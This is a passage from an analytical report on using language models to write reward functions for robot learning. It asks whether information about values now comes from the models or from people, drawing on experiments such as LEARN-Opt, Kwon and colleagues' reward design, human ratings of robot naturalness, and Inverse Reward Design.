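Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt with six small or mid-sized models from three families, and with a combination in which GPT-4.1 nano wrote the rewards and the larger GPT-4.1 mini evaluated them. Almost every version did worse on average than the simulator's own reward. But the best of ten searches beat the simulator's reward on four of the five tasks with nearly every model. On the fifth task, the humanoid, only the combination beat it. The cheapest models' best rewards were about as good as those of the larger models.

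Searching over many candidate rewards narrows the gap between weak and strong models. Suppose a weak model writes a good reward 10% of the time and a strong one 30% of the time. On a single attempt, the strong model is three times as likely to succeed. If each writes 16 rewards independently, the chance of getting at least one good reward is 81% for the weak model (1 − 0.9^16) and more than 99% for the strong one (1 − 0.7^16).

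The weak model's good reward is only useful if something, such as a hand-written metric, can identify it among the 16.

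## Whether value information now comes from language models

Picking the good reward out of 16 requires a standard for what counts as good. Inverse reinforcement learning was meant to infer this standard from people's behavior. Since 2023, several writers have argued that language models already contain much of this standard.

### Versions of the claim

The essay *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences* ties the claim to inverse reinforcement learning. Its author had earlier shown that deducing a possibly irrational agent's goals from its behaviour requires an extra assumption about how the two are related. For example, a weak move by the chess champion Garry Kasparov is surely a mistake if he is playing the computer Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, but he may be trying to lose if he is playing his young daughter.

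GPT-3 sensibly answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to beat the computer, but that with his daughter he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. The author concludes that language models "do overcome" the problem of learning goals from behaviour, with two caveats. A model's words have to refer to the right things in the world, and its concepts have to extend sensibly to situations nobody has described yet.

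Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and that people could before long ask such a model which outcomes are good and treat its answers as a value function. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier writing the essay discusses, replied that the hard part was shaping what a system prefers, and that he had never expected it to be predicting human judgements. Another commenter objected that a short program could just as well "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good".

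A version of Yudkowsky's distinction applies to reward design, where the language model and the agent are separate programs. Information in the language model about how to open a drawer considerately affects the robot arm only if the model writes it into the reward code, the search keeps that code, and training succeeds.

*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that people can now convey their intent to a computer, which they could not do ten years ago. It calls the alignment problem tractable but not solved, and says that choosing the values remains "a difficult philosophical, political, and social problem".

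None of these three essays makes the strong claim that information about values now comes from language models and no longer from people. In Barnett's essay, somebody still asks the questions, and *Alignment is proven tractable* describes developers carefully writing down what they want. When the Eureka and LEARN-Opt papers call their systems free of human intervention or fully autonomous, they are describing work that people no longer do during the search. But the strong claim is close to these descriptions, so it is worth testing.

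### Outcome, method and manner

Whether value information now comes from language models depends on the kind of information. In the drawer task, "open by more than 0.39" specifies an outcome, reaching for the handle before pulling is part of the method, and not rattling the glasses inside concerns the manner. Outcome and manner are value information, and method is know-how.

One way to find out where each kind of information comes from is to change the human input while keeping the model the same, then change the model while keeping the human input the same. This shows what each one affects, not what share of the credit it deserves. For example, a letter needs both an address and a postal service to arrive, so neither can be given a percentage of the credit. But changing the address sends the letter to a different house, whereas the choice of postal service mostly affects whether it gets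 there.

For information about method, both the prompt and the model matter. In the grid puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5's first attempts scored about 21 points higher when the prompt included full documentation and a list of known mistakes. With the same prompt, Claude Opus 5 scored 32 points higher than Haiku on the harder puzzle. People's know-how and a stronger model can therefore partly replace each other, and models keep getting stronger. The claim that information now comes from language models is largely right for method.

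In Eureka's door tasks, whether the hands learn to open or close the doors still depends on the direction of the inequality that a person wrote in the fitness function F. If that direction were wrong, a better model would only reach the wrong result sooner. Changing the model instead gives limited evidence. Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt with several models on the same tasks, but they scored every model with the same hand-written metrics, so a model that interpreted the goal differently would have looked like a worse model.

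### Inferring what a user wants

The best evidence for the claim comes from an experiment that predates Eureka. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 as the reward function instead of having it write one. Before training, a user describes an objective or gives a few examples of it. During training, a program turns the outcome of each episode into text and prompts GPT-3 for a yes or no on whether the outcome meets the user's objective. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

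The researchers tried this on three kinds of game. For each objective, they also wrote a true reward, which they used only to check the results.

| Game | What GPT-3 receives from the user | Agent's accuracy, comparison method | Agent's accuracy, GPT-3 | Agent's accuracy, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting a split of money | Ten labelled examples, or one with an explanation | 67% | 90% | 100% |
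| Two-player games with four possible outcomes | The name of an objective, such as "equality" | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| Bargaining over books, hats and balls | Three labelled examples with explanations | 33% | 80% | 84% |

In the first and third games, the comparison method is an ordinary supervised model trained on the same examples. In the second, it is GPT-3 with no objective in its prompt.

In the money game, one user might reject any offer below 30% of the total and another any offer below 60%. With ten examples, the supervised model did about as well as GPT-3. With a single example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate, while the supervised model, which could not use explanations, became less accurate. When Kwon and colleagues removed the explanation, GPT-3's accuracy in labelling offers fell by about 32% on average. This drop makes sense because both users would reject an offer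 of 25%, so GPT-3 needed the user's reason to distinguish between them.

The two-player games come closest to the strong claim, since the user gives little more than the name of an objective and GPT-3 supplies the definition. Agents trained on its answers were always right for "total welfare" and "equality", and right 75% of the time for "Pareto-optimality" (no player can do better without another doing worse) and "Rawlsian fairness" (the worse-off player does as well as possible). GPT-3 got the definition of Rawlsian fairness only partly right. It also did worse on most objectives when the researchers shuffled which payoffs went with which moves, so it was probably relying on memorized information about famous games.

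Picking one of four named objectives takes only two bits of information, but the choice determines which outcomes count as good. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can cooperate or betray the other. Mutual betrayal satisfies equality but not Pareto-optimality, which is satisfied when one player betrays a partner who cooperates. GPT-3 can explain both objectives, but a person still has to say which one they want.

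A small user study shows this most directly. Ten people each chose a negotiating style for their agent, such as polite, stubborn or ambitious, and could make up their own. Each picked three sample negotiations, marked whether each one showed the style, and explained why. Kwon and colleagues trained one agent with these answers and another with every "yes" and "no" swapped. The users then rated how well each agent matched their style on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the first an average of 3.72 and the second 1.56.

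The model was the same for both agents, and reversing three labels was enough to turn a good match into a poor one. The study is very small, and an agent with the opposite style is easy to beat. A third agent, trained without user input, would have shown how close GPT-3's default standard for good negotiation came to what people wanted. Still, four users chose styles like "considerate" and four chose styles like "competitive", so no single default could have suited them all.

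Later work has kept the person in this role. In *Masked IRL*, the robot has to serve many preferences, each with its own underlying reward. Language specifies what the person wants and suggests which parts of the scene are relevant, so the robot can ignore the rest. The paper still calls language "an unreliable standalone signal" of precise intent and continues to use demonstrations.

### Trade-offs and who answers the questions

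Users also differ in how much of one good thing they would give up for another. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose a procedure for non-experts, who start from a task description and ask why each objective matters. For example, a driver avoids tolls to save money and avoids traffic to save time. They then find something measurable for each underlying objective, such as the trip's cost and duration, and select a small set of measures that covers these objectives. The reward is a weighted sum of the selected measures.

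The weights come from "would you rather" questions. Suppose one trip takes 20 minutes and costs $5 in tolls, and another takes 30 minutes and is free. Someone who prefers the toll road values their time at more than 50 cents a minute. The procedure picks each question so that the answer rules out about half of the remaining combinations of weights, so ten answers would leave roughly a thousandth of the original combinations.

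A language model could do the early steps well, since most people would agree on why drivers avoid tolls. It could also answer the questions, since Shi and Knox allow the decisions to come from a human expert, an algorithm or any other source. But the procedure recovers the weights of whoever answers. If a model answers for a passenger who is late for a funeral, the calculation still works, but it produces the model's weights instead of the passenger's.

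### Manner, as people judged it

In the experiments so far, the user asked for something. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examines how a robot does a task when nobody specifies the manner. Two of the paper's researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies from 22 tasks, chosen to cover a range of benchmark scores. They rated each clip on a five-point scale for completion, meaning whether the robot did the task. For 214 of the clips, they also rated naturalness, meaning whether the robot did the task the way they expected. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

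| Benchmark | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human completion rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (hopping, balancing and so on) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (helping a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| All | 257 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

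The overall averages are nearly identical, but only because two large disagreements cancel out. On Assistax, raters gave higher scores than the benchmark did. They could see the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the right spot. On HumanoidBench, they gave much lower scores than the benchmark, which rewards staying upright and moving forward, because they did not consider what they saw to be walking.

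Of the 67 humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Across that benchmark, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident about every one. The policies flailed. To check whether this was an oddity of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops along facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much as the trained ones.

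The hand-written policies show that people share some of the blame with the language model. People wrote the reference reward, which was used to rank the candidates for the supervised methods on this benchmark, and it rewards rocking in place. People can leave manner out of a specification just as easily as a model can. "Walk" is also an awkward test of manner, because a robot that hops backwards has arguably not walked. The low completion ratings suggest that the raters agreed.

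The problem was less common on tasks where manner and outcome are easier to separate. Raters gave 75 clips high scores for completion, and 11 of these (15%) scored low on naturalness. The scratching policy described earlier, which scored well on the reference reward, is an extreme example. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force. The researchers describe this as enough to cause severe pain, citing an international standard for robots that work near people.

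These ratings have clear limits. Both raters were among the paper's authors. On the clips they both saw, their completion ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83, but their naturalness ratings had one of only 0.54, based on just 17 clips. The raters were often unsure what "natural" should mean for tasks that involved handling objects or helping patients.

More importantly, the search had no instruction to produce natural movement. Task descriptions mostly specify the result, not the manner, and the ranking signals measured reward or completion. Claude Opus 5 almost certainly contains information about what walking looks like, but the ratings show that this information did not reliably shape the robot's movement. The reward code may have left it out, the search may have selected other code, or training may have failed. Running the same search with "walk naturally" in the description would help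 separate these explanations.

Earlier experiments suggest that asking does help. A four-legged robot walked in the lab when the model was given a safety instruction and fell on its face without one. Four short comments gave Eureka's humanoid a run that people preferred. In Gran Turismo, replacing a person's comments with a model's cut the number of searches that met the conduct limits from ten to three. Each of these experiments changed the human input but kept the same model writing the rewards. Doing the reverse, by giving a series of stronger models a description that doesn't mention manner, would show whether models are learning to supply that detail themselves. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did not vary its models, but it suggests that better searches will probably widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness is part of the objective or the feedback.

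### Knowledge that people wrote down

A language model learns about values from text that people wrote, which could be seen as a reason to dismiss the whole claim. *Alignment is proven tractable* makes this point in the models' favour, arguing that a system that learns to imitate human language learns human norms along with the grammar.

Language models also get value information from human feedback. One reader of the Kasparov essay tried its prompts on the original GPT-3 and got "creative but unhelpful" answers. The sensible answers came from a later version that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback. The reader pointed out that somebody had chosen who would give that feedback and what they should aim for. So a model that fills in what a user left unsaid draws on the writing of millions of people and on a company's choices about how it should behave.

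All of this is true, but the strong claim is about whether the person who wants the drawer opened still has to specify anything. For that question, what other people wrote years ago is a separate source from this person's instruction today, because it describes what people tend to want rather than what this person wants.

The more people's preferences differ, the more information the instruction still has to add, even if a model has exact figures for how common each preference is. If 95% of people want their drawers opened gently, identifying a user's preference takes only 0.29 bits on average, and a model that defaults to gentle opening will usually be right. If people split evenly, it takes a full bit, and the figures don't help predict what the user wants. Kwon and colleagues' negotiators were close to an even split. This also explains why models do well on robot benchmarks, where almost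 everyone wants the same behavior. Generated rewards for the robot arm were close to the human ones from the first draft, and ERA-U ranked second overall without a human metric.

### A metric as evidence of what its author wants

So far, this report has treated the hand-written metric F as the definition of success. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a robot should treat any reward a person writes as evidence about what the person wants. In their example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to cross grass and dirt, and rewards it for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The deployed robot then encounters lava. Alice's reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows the reward literally drives into the lava.

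Singh and colleagues had explained the difference between the reward and the designer's goal by the limits of the agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the limits of the designer, who can only think of so many situations. They assume that the chance of a designer writing a particular reward is proportional to

e^(βV)

where V is how well the resulting behaviour serves the designer's true goal in the situations they had in mind, and β measures how good they are at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives the probability of each true goal, given the reward that the designer wrote. Inverse reinforcement learning works in a similar way, but starts from a person's behaviour instead of a reward they wrote. Since a penalty for lava would have changed nothing on grass and dirt, Alice's leaving it out is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. A cautious robot therefore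 drives around it.

The same reading applies to the drawer test. Suppose its author could have written "the drawer is open" or "the drawer is open and the arm did not yank it", and chose the shorter test. If every arm the author had in mind pulls gently, both tests lead to the same behaviour, so the choice gives no information about whether the author objects to yanking.

Suppose instead that the author had seen arms yank the drawer half the time under the shorter test and never under the longer one. For an author who cares about yanking, V is 0.5 for the shorter test and 1 for the longer one. With β set to 5, that author would choose the shorter test only 8% of the time, compared with 50% for an indifferent author. If the two kinds of author were equally likely to begin with, choosing the shorter test lowers the chance that this author cares to 13%, but leaving something out is informative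 only if the author had a reason to think of it.

When the metric contains no information about yanking, the robot has to rely on what people usually want, and a language model is a good source for that. RDA's judge did something similar when it marked down a robot for leaning on a box that was already moving towards its destination, although the instruction in that case mentioned hands. On this view, the model supplies the starting assumptions, and the metric, the instruction and any later comments are evidence that can overturn them.

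In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the true reward is too complex for anyone to write out exactly, so the agent always optimises a substitute. A model judge's rating is also a substitute. Replacing F with that rating may approximate the true reward better, but the agent would still be optimising an approximation.

People can still check a system when every source is only evidence, because they can keep adding evidence, as the person watching Eureka's humanoid did on seeing the duck walk. Treating the reference reward as evidence mainly matters when two sources conflict. Someone who takes it as the definition of success has to call the 3-kilonewton scratch a good one, whereas someone who treats it as evidence has a reason to change it if the patient complains.

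### From robots to human values in general

The claim that value information now comes from language models looks stronger in robot experiments than it would elsewhere. Each task has one goal, which hardly anyone disputes, and a result that researchers can measure. The tasks are also well known enough that a model may have read about them. General-purpose models have none of these advantages. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can list all the possible uses and outputs of such a model, so nobody can write a test for each.

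In one respect, robot tasks may understate how well models judge outcomes in general. People have written far more about honesty and fairness than about how hard to press when scratching an arm, and a model can judge a written dilemma without guessing at forces from 20 video frames. Barnett's claim that models judge outcomes about as well as an average person could therefore be true even though models cannot reliably tell whether a robot has washed somebody properly.

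But matching an average person's judgment settles only the questions on which people mostly agree. A robot that washes patients will soon face questions on which they disagree. A patient may want not to be rushed, the care home may want to finish the morning's washes on schedule, and the patient's daughter may want him washed more often than he would like. A language model can probably describe all three preferences accurately, but the reward function also needs a weight for each, and the descriptions don't determine those weights.
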